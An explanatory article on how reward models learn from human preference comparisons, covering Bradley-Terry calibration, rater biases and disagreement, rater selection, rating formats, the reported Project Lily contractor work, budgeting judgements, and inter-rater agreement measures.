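# Calibrating reward models against human raters and correcting for the raters' biases

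## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train the language model that the public will use. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for qualities such as tact or clarity, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer.

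Raters (also called annotators, labellers or evaluators) make the comparisons. The reward model picks up their values, along with their carelessness, shared prejudices and differences of opinion. Calibrating a reward model means making its scores correspond to the share of people who prefer each answer. Correcting for the raters' biases is a separate task, because a well-calibrated model still reproduces those biases.

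### From a prompt to a policy

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating written examples. They give it a prompt, and it produces two or more answers. A rater picks the better answer, or ranks them if there are more than two. The prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them make up a preference pair, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

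In some interfaces, raters also mark how much better the preferred answer is. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used an eight-point scale between the two answers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, part of Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the team reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, which discarded the strength of the preference.

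The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output one number for a prompt and its answer instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Developers train a language model, called the policy, to obtain high scores from the reward model. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring wording more likely. No rater looks at these answers during the run. By Lambert's account, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the policy, so the comparisons on the first 33,000 prompts stood in for human judgement on everything the policy wrote afterwards. A penalty keeps the policy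 close to the model it started from, to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Companies now repeat the cycle many times, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers.

Developers have had cheaper alternatives to human comparisons for some years. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) rates such checks as cheaper and less subjective than the alternatives. Lambert estimates that AI feedback costs less than a cent per judgement, while human feedback costs from one dollar to more than ten. Developers in 2026 still use human preferences where no right answer exists (tone, style, which of two explanations is clearer), for difficult cases that they route away from AI judges, and for evaluation. Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous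 answers, reached revenue of about $100 million a year within roughly eight months of starting to sell preference tests to companies, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Developers also reuse old preference datasets. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage that takes 75,815 prompts from a public set of human preferences but gets every score from a ready-made reward model instead of training on the human labels.

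### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most use the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Every competitor has a strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An answer of strength 7 therefore beats an answer of strength 3 in seven comparisons out of ten. Reward models work with the logarithm of strength, which can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

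P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = score of A − score of B

If A scores 1 point more than B, then e^(−1) is 0.37, and the formula gives a 1/1.37, or 73%, probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from the raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. A 70/30 split in favor of A corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

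Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the raters' choices. For each preference pair the loss is:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = score of chosen − score of rejected

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and seven choose A. The average loss is then lowest when A leads by about 0.85, because a wider gap would raise the loss on the three dissenting labels by more than it would lower the loss on the other seven. A lead of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% probability that a rater prefers A, so the model learns a probability even though each label records only which answer won.

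However, ten raters seldom judge the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical training set compares each answer with only one other, once. By contrast, the public arena that ranks chatbots by the same formula had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model can learn from so few comparisons per answer because it takes the text of the answers as input, which lets it combine evidence from similar pairs. When it predicts 70% for a particular pair, it is inferring that figure from other pairs, not from a count of raters who judged this one.

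Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the formula's output nor the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and set it so that answers written by their raters averaged 0. Since both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged.

Scores in *Rufus-Air* show how far apart the levels can lie. Its reward model gave the two sides of the pairs in one public dataset average scores of 17.06 and 12.08, and the two sides in another −4.23 and −8.41. The lower average in the first dataset is about 16 points above the higher average in the second. A gap that size between two answers to the same prompt would predict a near-certain preference, but the formula doesn't apply to answers to different prompts. It does apply to the gaps within the pairs,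 which average 4.98 and 4.18. The first dataset's answers are far longer and may well be better, but comparisons within each prompt can't show whether they are.

### Calibration, accuracy and correctness

Calibration is how closely a reward model's predicted preference probabilities match the shares of people who prefer each answer. To check it, developers take pairs of answers that weren't used in training, group them by the size of the score gap, and count how often raters chose the higher-scoring answer. In the invented figures below, the third column describes a perfectly calibrated model, and the fourth describes the same model with all its scores doubled.

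| Score gap | Predicted share for the higher-scored answer | Observed share, calibrated model | Observed share, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The doubled model is overconfident: when it predicts that nine in ten raters will prefer an answer, only three in four do. Bai and colleagues checked their own reward models in this way. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues vouched for this result only on answers like those in the training set, which is an important limit because policy training produces new kinds of answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats openly available reward models as potentially overconfident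 and adjusts their probabilities before using them. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant, would completely correct the doubled model.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. Doubling every score, or making any other change that preserves the order of the answers, leaves accuracy unchanged. *PEBS* (2026), which fits a separate scale and zero point to each rater, notes that pair accuracy therefore cannot show any gain from shrinking those scales towards a common one, and that only measures that depend on the size of the predictions can.

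A reward model can also be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. If it gives every answer the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that raters will prefer the first answer in each pair, and when the answers are in random order, raters do prefer the first one half the time. Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any model can be. Where raters split 70/30, the best possible model matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little without the raters' agreement rate.

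Whether calibration matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which is true for picking the best answer from a batch. Policy training often depends on the size of the scores too, because the algorithm weighs the score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, unless the algorithm rescales the scores first.

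A reward model can be calibrated and accurate against its raters and still prefer wrong answers. Suppose a prompt asks why summer is warmer than winter. One answer gives the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause, and the other gives the tilt of its axis, which is correct. If 70% of raters prefer the answer about distance, a calibrated reward model scores it 0.85 higher than the correct one. The model has matched its raters exactly, and the policy will learn the wrong explanation from it. Lambert observes that the chosen answer in a preference pair is only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. No statistic that uses only the raters' choices can reveal the mistake, because the choices contain it.

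### Three reasons for a 70/30 split

One pair of answers can illustrate the different reasons raters disagree. A prompt asks what to do about a minor burn. Answer A says in two sentences to hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes and then cover it loosely. Answer B gives the same advice under four headings, with background on how skin heals. Of ten raters, seven choose B and three choose A. The reward model receives the same ten labels whatever the reason for the split, and the best fit scores B 0.85 higher than A.

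Raters sometimes choose the worse answer because they are tired or click the wrong button. These random errors differ from rater to rater, and some of the choices would change if the same raters saw the pair again. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. On that assumption, an observed split of 70/30 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, and a split of 90/10 to a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20. Random error makes clear wins look narrower than they are. Developers can reduce it by averaging more judgements per pair and by using more careful raters.

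Or perhaps the seven mistook length and headings for thoroughness, and would have chosen A if they had asked what B added. An error that many raters make in the same direction is called shared bias, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot correct for it. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each rater adds a personal bias to each score before comparing the two, and the formula follows if the differences between those biases have a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, centred on zero. If every rater instead adds a full point for B's length, the observed gap of 0.85 corresponds to a true gap of −0.15, and without the bias A would win narrowly, with 54%. Adding ten thousand raters with the same bias would only make the estimate of the wrong figure more precise. Correcting the error requires a different question to the raters, an expert's judgement, or a correction for length in the reward model.

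Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The bias in human data is low only in comparison, since he also warns that raters tend to favor flattery, length and formatting.

The last possibility is that nobody made a mistake. The seven wanted to understand burns, and the three pictured someone at the sink with a sore hand. Genuine disagreement comes from different values or needs, and it would persist through a second round of rating and a careful explanation of both answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual treatment mathematically. Each rater has a private set of scores, and the reward model fits the average of the raters' choice probabilities. If seven people would nearly always choose B and three would nearly always choose A, the average is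 about 70% for B, and the resulting score gap of 0.85 doesn't match the preferences of any of the ten. A policy trained to maximize the score will then give everyone the long answer. Developers can preserve the minority's choices in the data with a soft label, which records the 70/30 split instead of a single winner. But to serve the person at the sink, the policy also needs some information about who is asking.

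## Choosing the raters and the question they answer

Developers need to decide whose judgement a reward model should reproduce before they recruit raters, write instructions or count errors. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a swear word in a hit song means. Two answers give the same explanation, but answer A prints the word and answer B hides most of it behind asterisks. The developer's policy is to print such words, but a rater chooses B. She has made a mistake if the reward model should reproduce the developer's judgement, but not if it should reproduce public opinion, because then her choice is one response in a poll.

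### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles a rater can play. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own preferences to the many cases the designers have no time to judge. Under this model, developers should recruit people likely to choose as the designers would, and drop those who diverge too far. The instructions should point to the designers' standard, for example "Which answer best fits company policy?" Developers can check the work with gold items, which are test items with a trusted answer, here the designers' own. They can also check whether raters agree with each other, since all raters are applying the same standard. A designer who thinks a rater got a case wrong overrules the rater.

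In the evidence model, raters give the developers new information. It may be a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine. In that case, developers should recruit people who know the subject and ask them to use that knowledge ("Given what you know, is this true?"). Agreement between raters is a useful sign that they are right, because the right dose doesn't depend on who is judging. A gold item helps only if its answer comes from somebody better informed than the raters.

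Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find an answer offensive. Developers can recruit a representative group and ask for their own reactions, or recruit people who are good at judging public opinion and ask what most people would think. Coyne advises against using agreement or gold items to validate this kind of judgement. If the community splits 60/40, the ratings should show that split, and a quality check that removes the 40% would erase it.

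Under the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random, representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to follow even when the designers disagree with them. The question should make the consequences clear, for example "Should the system be able to produce this answer?" Agreement and gold items are again the wrong tests, since the group is setting the standard. Developers can still check that the selection was fair and that they carried out the group's decisions.

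Coyne matches the models to different questions. Extension suits matters of style, because a company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Evidence suits questions about medicine doses and offensive language. He recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but argues that whether the chatbot should state it is a question of democratic legitimacy. This is the most debatable of his matches, because a panel that voted for refusal would also be deciding whether users receive a true answer, and a reward model trained on its votes would record only that people preferred the refusal.

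Some combinations are contradictory. A developer can't select raters for agreeing with its staff and then present their choices as the public's. Coyne warns that doing so lets a company appear to share responsibility for its system's behavior while keeping control of it. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's view. He proposes splitting the work into separate questions, each with suitable raters and checks. That costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

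The argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions change the way raters approach their task. Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording can shift people's answers substantially, which is good reason to expect an effect.

### Two choices from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite approaches in the papers that established RLHF for chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that in training InstructGPT they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classifies this as extension, and the way they recruited raters fits that classification. They compared applicants' rankings of answers with their own and normally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They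 also scored answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

When researchers screen out people who see things differently, the remaining raters agree with each other partly because of the screening. Their agreement may indicate that they understood the task, but it can't establish that the public shares their view.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't filter them by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

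Coyne reads Anthropic's approach as treating workers' judgements as evidence, but it's unclear what they were evidence of. A worker left to define "harmless" might report a fact about danger, a guess at public opinion or a personal taste. The workers weren't a representative sample, so their average judgement couldn't represent the public's either. Coyne finds inconsistencies at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' views into supposedly independent judgements. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups, which only matters if raters know something the researchers don't. Its instructions also told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters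 so often disagree.

### Crowdworkers, representative samples and users

Most paid raters are crowdworkers or contractors. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist in California who works through a platform called Outlier, using a rubric to rate answers in real, anonymized chats from products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI. Most of her projects pay an average of $17 to $20 an hour. Such workers suit the extension model well because developers can train them, test them with gold items and dismiss them. But crowdworkers are self-selected, and they seldom know what the person who wrote the prompt needed.

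Representative samples address the problem of who judges. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers focused on values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree. Since every score is linked to a profile, other researchers can check how the preferred model changes when they include different people. The design suits gathering evidence about community opinion, and could give participants' judgments authority if a developer agreed to follow the results. However, the sample can't represent most of the 75 countries because it averages only 20 people per country.

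Diverse raters can still be careless. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, from large and diverse groups of raters. Even that many ratings weren't enough to reliably separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, badly designed tasks and poor test items.

Developers can also ask the people who use the product. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. Someone who asks how to treat a burnt hand while standing at the sink knows that two sentences are enough, while a paid rater has to guess. Users' choices also cost the developer very little. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the developer can't give them gold items or ask them to judge the same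 pair twice.

Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength, inferring each user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger model, and discarding the choices of inattentive users. In its simplest form, the method assumes that attentive users would all prefer the stronger model equally often. An attentive user who likes the weaker model's brevity would therefore look inattentive, and the filter would remove a genuine disagreement. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails. Even a perfect filter would leave only people who use the product and bother to click. Their choices may be what a company wants when deciding on style, but they are a poor basis for claims about the public.

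### What each question format loses

Researchers haven't agreed on the best way to ask raters for a judgement. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective questions. The common formats all discard some information, so the choice depends on which information the developer can do without.

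In a **pairwise choice**, the rater picks the better of two answers. This is quick, and raters don't have to agree on what a "good" answer is. But the choice doesn't record why the answer won, whether either answer was acceptable, or how much better the winner was. Collecting more choices doesn't fully recover how much better it was, because the Bradley-Terry model treats how widespread a preference is as a measure of how strong it is. If 100 raters all find A very slightly better, A wins 100 to 0, and the fitted score gap is as wide as the model allows. If 70 find A far better and 30 find B slightly better, the gap is only 0.85.

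**Rating scale.** The rater scores each answer, for example from 1 to 7. Scores can show that both answers are bad, or that one is much better. However, people use scales differently. Suppose a lenient rater gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 7, and a strict rater gives them a 2 and a 3. Both prefer B by one point, but if the lenient rater had scored only A and the strict rater only B, A would have appeared to win by three points. Developers can avoid this by having the same rater score all the answers to a prompt and using only the order of the scores. Scores of 6, 6, 5 and 3 then yield five preference pairs and one tie, but using only the order discards the sizes of the gaps.

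Anthropic's eight-point scale for comparing two answers combines the two formats. It records how strongly a rater prefers one answer, and the same rater always sees both. One rater may still call an answer "much better" when another who prefers it just as strongly calls it "slightly better".

Raters can judge qualities such as correctness and brevity one at a time, giving each its own score. Coyne favors this because "helpfulness" is several qualities, and he cites experiments in which judgements of separate aspects worked better than overall ones. It also lets a developer have knowledgeable raters judge the facts and people trained in its house style judge the tone.

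The format doesn't record the rater's overall verdict, so the developer has to choose how to weight the attributes. Suppose the previous section's two answers about a minor burn both get 5 out of 5 for correctness. The short answer gets 3 for completeness and 5 for brevity, and the long one gets 5 and 2. With equal weights, the short answer wins by 13 to 12. If completeness counts double, the long answer wins by 17 to 16. The developer can't tell from either total which answer the rater would have chosen. Scoring several attributes also takes longer, and a rater who likes an answer may score it higher on every attribute.

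Without a "no preference" option, raters who see no difference have to pick one of the answers anyway, and their arbitrary choices look like real preferences. A 50/50 result might then mean that everyone was indifferent, or that half strongly preferred each answer. A "no preference" button separates the two cases, but it also lets tired raters avoid making a judgment, and it loses faint preferences that raters would have expressed if forced to choose. A single button also can't distinguish "equally good" from "equally bad" or "I can't tell".

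The developer must also decide how to handle ties. Suppose 40 raters choose A, 20 choose B and 40 have no preference. Discarding the ties leaves a 67/33 split and a score gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives a 60/40 split and a gap of 0.41. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues split the vote when a rater called two clips equally good and discarded the pair when the rater couldn't compare them.

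### Project Lily

A leak in September 2026 revealed how OpenAI now words some of its instructions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The contractors read the user's prompt, write a summary of what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Writing the summary makes them commit to an interpretation before they judge the replies, and it would let a supervisor see when a low score came from a contractor misreading the request. One instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

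According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors score replies from 1 to 7. OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". The rules are detailed. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but mustn't claim personal experience with a phrase such as "as a chef, I like to".

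Most of this work is extension, because OpenAI has decided how ChatGPT should sound and the contractors apply its decision to thousands of conversations. But they don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, as Tom's Hardware points out, even though the guide lists accuracy as part of an excellent response. A score of 7 is therefore weak evidence that a reply is true. A reward model trained on these scores alone would learn about style and intent, and developers would need another way to judge accuracy. Having different people judge style and accuracy is consistent with Coyne's advice, as long as nobody later treats the style score as a measure of overall quality.

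A contractor also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Changing rules are a particular problem for extension, because they change the right answer. If OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis in June, a reply that earned a 6 in May might earn a 4 in July from an equally careful rater. Pooling the two scores would train the reward model on a mixture of the old policy and the new one. Developers can prevent this by storing the guidelines version with every score, then either comparing scores only within a version or re-rating the old replies.

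The contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT, which helps them guess what the user needs. Cox notes that the summary can include personal details and a rough location. OpenAI runs conversations through a privacy filter first, but admits that sensitive information can get through.

### Dividing the budget between pairs and raters

A developer with a budget for 10,000 judgements could ask one rater about each of 10,000 pairs, or 25 raters about each of 400. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, which gives a good overall impression, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals, which reveals more about each dish. They recommend rating many items with few raters each to find majority labels, and using more than ten raters per item to capture the range of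 opinion.

The advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. It concerns evaluating which of two models is better, and the researchers didn't train any reward models. They estimated how opinions vary in each of five sets of human labels, then simulated human ratings and the output of two models. Model A had the same distribution of opinions as the humans, and model B mixed in a set amount of noise. The researchers looked for the smallest number of human ratings that would show, with statistical significance, that A was better.

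They measured "better" in several ways. Accuracy compares only the most common label for each item. Total variation compares the full distribution of labels, so it distinguishes a 55/45 split from a 95/5 split. The table gives the cheapest successful design for each dataset when model B contained 30% noise.

| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
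|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Comparing models by accuracy usually requires few raters per item. With many responses per item, the most common label is the same for both models, so model B scores as well as the other model despite its noise. Total variation requires many raters per item because one or two responses are too few to estimate a distribution.

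The designs in the right-hand columns shouldn't be copied directly, because they used only one to eight items (total ratings divided by raters per item). So few can be enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise in every item. A real chatbot may do well on cooking and badly on medicine, and eight conversations would probably miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected ratings.

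Their simulation also treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real raters along with their ratings. For toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The number needed for a measure of the full distribution rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

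The follow-up also weakens the simple rule about majority labels. One rater per item was still best for accuracy on toxic comments, but the cheapest successful designs used 40 per item on DICES and 100 on D3code. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, supports collecting fewer ratings per item on more items. For machine translation, rating every document in a set once produced more stable results than rating half as many twice. The study compared only one rater with two, so it doesn't contradict the finding that ten or more are better for measuring a spread of opinion.

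#### A budget of 10,000 judgements

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a new model's answers to the old one's. On average 55% do, but the share varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If different people judge each pair, the uncertainty in the measured average comes from the choice of prompts and from the choice of raters:

variance of the average = 0.04 / (number of prompts) + 0.2075 / 10,000

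The 0.04 is the square of the 20-point standard deviation. The 0.2075 is the remaining variation between people judging the same pair, and its contribution depends only on the total number of judgements. The table shows 95% margins of error, calculated with this formula for the average and with the binomial distribution for a single pair on which the public splits 70/30.

| Division of the budget | Margin on the average across prompts | Chance of finding the true majority on a 70/30 pair | Margin on the share for that pair |
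|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, 1 rater each | ±1.0 points | 70% | no useful estimate |
| 2,000 pairs, 5 raters each | ±1.3 points | 84% | ±40 points |
| 400 pairs, 25 raters each | ±2.2 points | 98% | ±18 points |

Collecting one rating per pair gives the best estimate of the average, because it covers the most prompts. It is unreliable for individual pairs, since the minority's choice would be recorded as the winner on three in ten of the pairs where raters split 70/30. With 25 raters per pair that almost never happens, but even 25 can't reliably distinguish a 70/30 split from a 60/40 one.

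The number of raters also matters. Suppose each rater has a personal leaning for or against the new model's style, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the same 25 people judge all 400 pairs, the margin of error on the average grows from 2.2 points to 4.5. If 500 people judge 20 pairs each, it is only 2.3. The developer pays for 10,000 judgements either way, so it is usually better to recruit more people and give each less work.

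#### Budgets for training

None of these results shows how to divide a budget for training a reward model between new pairs and repeated ratings. An evaluation treats each item as a separate measurement, but a reward model pools similar pairs. It can learn from 10,000 single ratings that raters tend to prefer direct answers, even if many of those ratings are unreliable. New prompts also teach it about subjects that the old prompts don't cover. These are good reasons to collect mostly single ratings for training, but they are arguments, not experimental results. The case for repeated ratings is stronger when the developer wants soft labels or needs to know which pairs raters disagree on.

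Repeated ratings are more clearly useful in testing. A calibration check that groups pairs by score gap needs only one rating per pair, because it measures the share of preferences across the whole group. But a group can match its predicted 70% even if raters split 90/10 on half of its pairs and 50/50 on the other half, and single ratings can't reveal this. One reasonable compromise is to use 7,500 judgements as single ratings for training and the other 2,500 to have 25 raters judge each of 100 test pairs. The test pairs would also show how often raters agree, which single ratings can't.

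## Measuring whether raters are careful, consistent and in agreement

Suppose 25 raters judge the same pair of answers, and 18 of them choose A. There are 300 ways to pick two of the raters, and in 174 of these the two made the same choice, so the agreement rate is 58%. For a whole dataset, developers average this rate over all the answer pairs that at least two people judged, which helps them estimate how noisy the labels are and how accurate a reward model could be. They can't tell from the average whether a rater who disagrees is careless or has different tastes, so they also ask the same rater the same question twice, or mix in questions with known answers.

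### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two people who choose by flipping coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In this invented example, two raters judged the same 100 pairs:

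| | Rater 2 chose the first answer | Rater 2 chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose the first answer | 38 | 12 |
| Rater 1 chose the second answer | 15 | 35 |

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Both choose the first answer on 38 pairs and the second on 35, so they agree on 73 pairs. Rater 1 chooses the first answer 50% of the time, and rater 2 chooses it 53% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the first answer on 0.50 × 0.53 = 26.5% of pairs and the second on 0.50 × 0.47 = 23.5%, so they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

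Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is much more common. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers harmless, and they agree on 84 harmless answers and 4 harmful ones. They agree on 88% of all answers, but on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them called harmful. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.33.

When raters use a scale, developers often measure agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. This suits a rating scale, but it can mislead when the reward model will be trained only on which answer won. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), kappa penalizes ratings of −1 and +1 as much as ratings of +1 and +3, even though only the first pair disagrees about which answer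 is better.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and several kinds of scale, even when each rater judged only some of the items. For the table above, alpha is also 0.46. Kappa and alpha are usually close when two raters have judged every item, so the choice matters mainly for datasets with many raters and many missing ratings.

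### Published agreement rates

The early RLHF papers reported simple agreement rates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI's raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data. A separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so high agreement doesn't require screening. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and found that researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time.

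If the answers appear in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, and these rates correspond to kappas between 0.26 and 0.55. The kappas can't be used to rank the three projects, because the raters in each project compared different answers, and even excellent raters will disagree about two nearly identical answers.

Recent datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their creators remove disagreements before measuring it. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 raters scored answers on several qualities. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks that included using up to five raters per answer and keeping the three who agreed most. *HelpSteer2* uses kappa rather than alpha because so few raters had judged the same sets of answers, although alpha is designed to handle such gaps.

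Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released the direct comparisons that raters had made alongside those scores, with three to five raters per pair. They reported kappa at each stage of the filtering:

| Ratings included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.489 |
| The three closest ratings per pair, without pairs where those three span more than two points | 0.843 |
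| As above, without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

A pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3 fails the filter because even its closest three ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly 10% of pairs that failed. They also excluded another 22% whose average rating rounded to zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. This left 7,118 pairs.

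Filtering of this kind would raise agreement even if the ratings contained no information. If five people each flipped a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would pick the same one, so a developer who kept the three most similar choices would record perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker with a six-point scale and sometimes only three raters, but filtering still raises agreement. The raw figure of 0.489 therefore better reflects how often people agree about such answers.

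Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure of all, a weighted kappa of 0.890, for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. As before, they calculated kappa after keeping the closest three ratings and dropping pairs with wide disagreement. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but the final figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

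Even within that dataset, a difference in kappa doesn't always mean a difference in agreement. Kappa is lowest for comparisons in languages other than English, at 0.857, against 0.896 for general questions. But the multilingual raters, who came from a different company, gave fewer strong verdicts, and weighted kappa falls when ratings are bunched together because chance agreement is higher. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the typical squared distance between two raters was about 0.8 or 0.9 in both groups, so the multilingual raters may have agreed just as closely.

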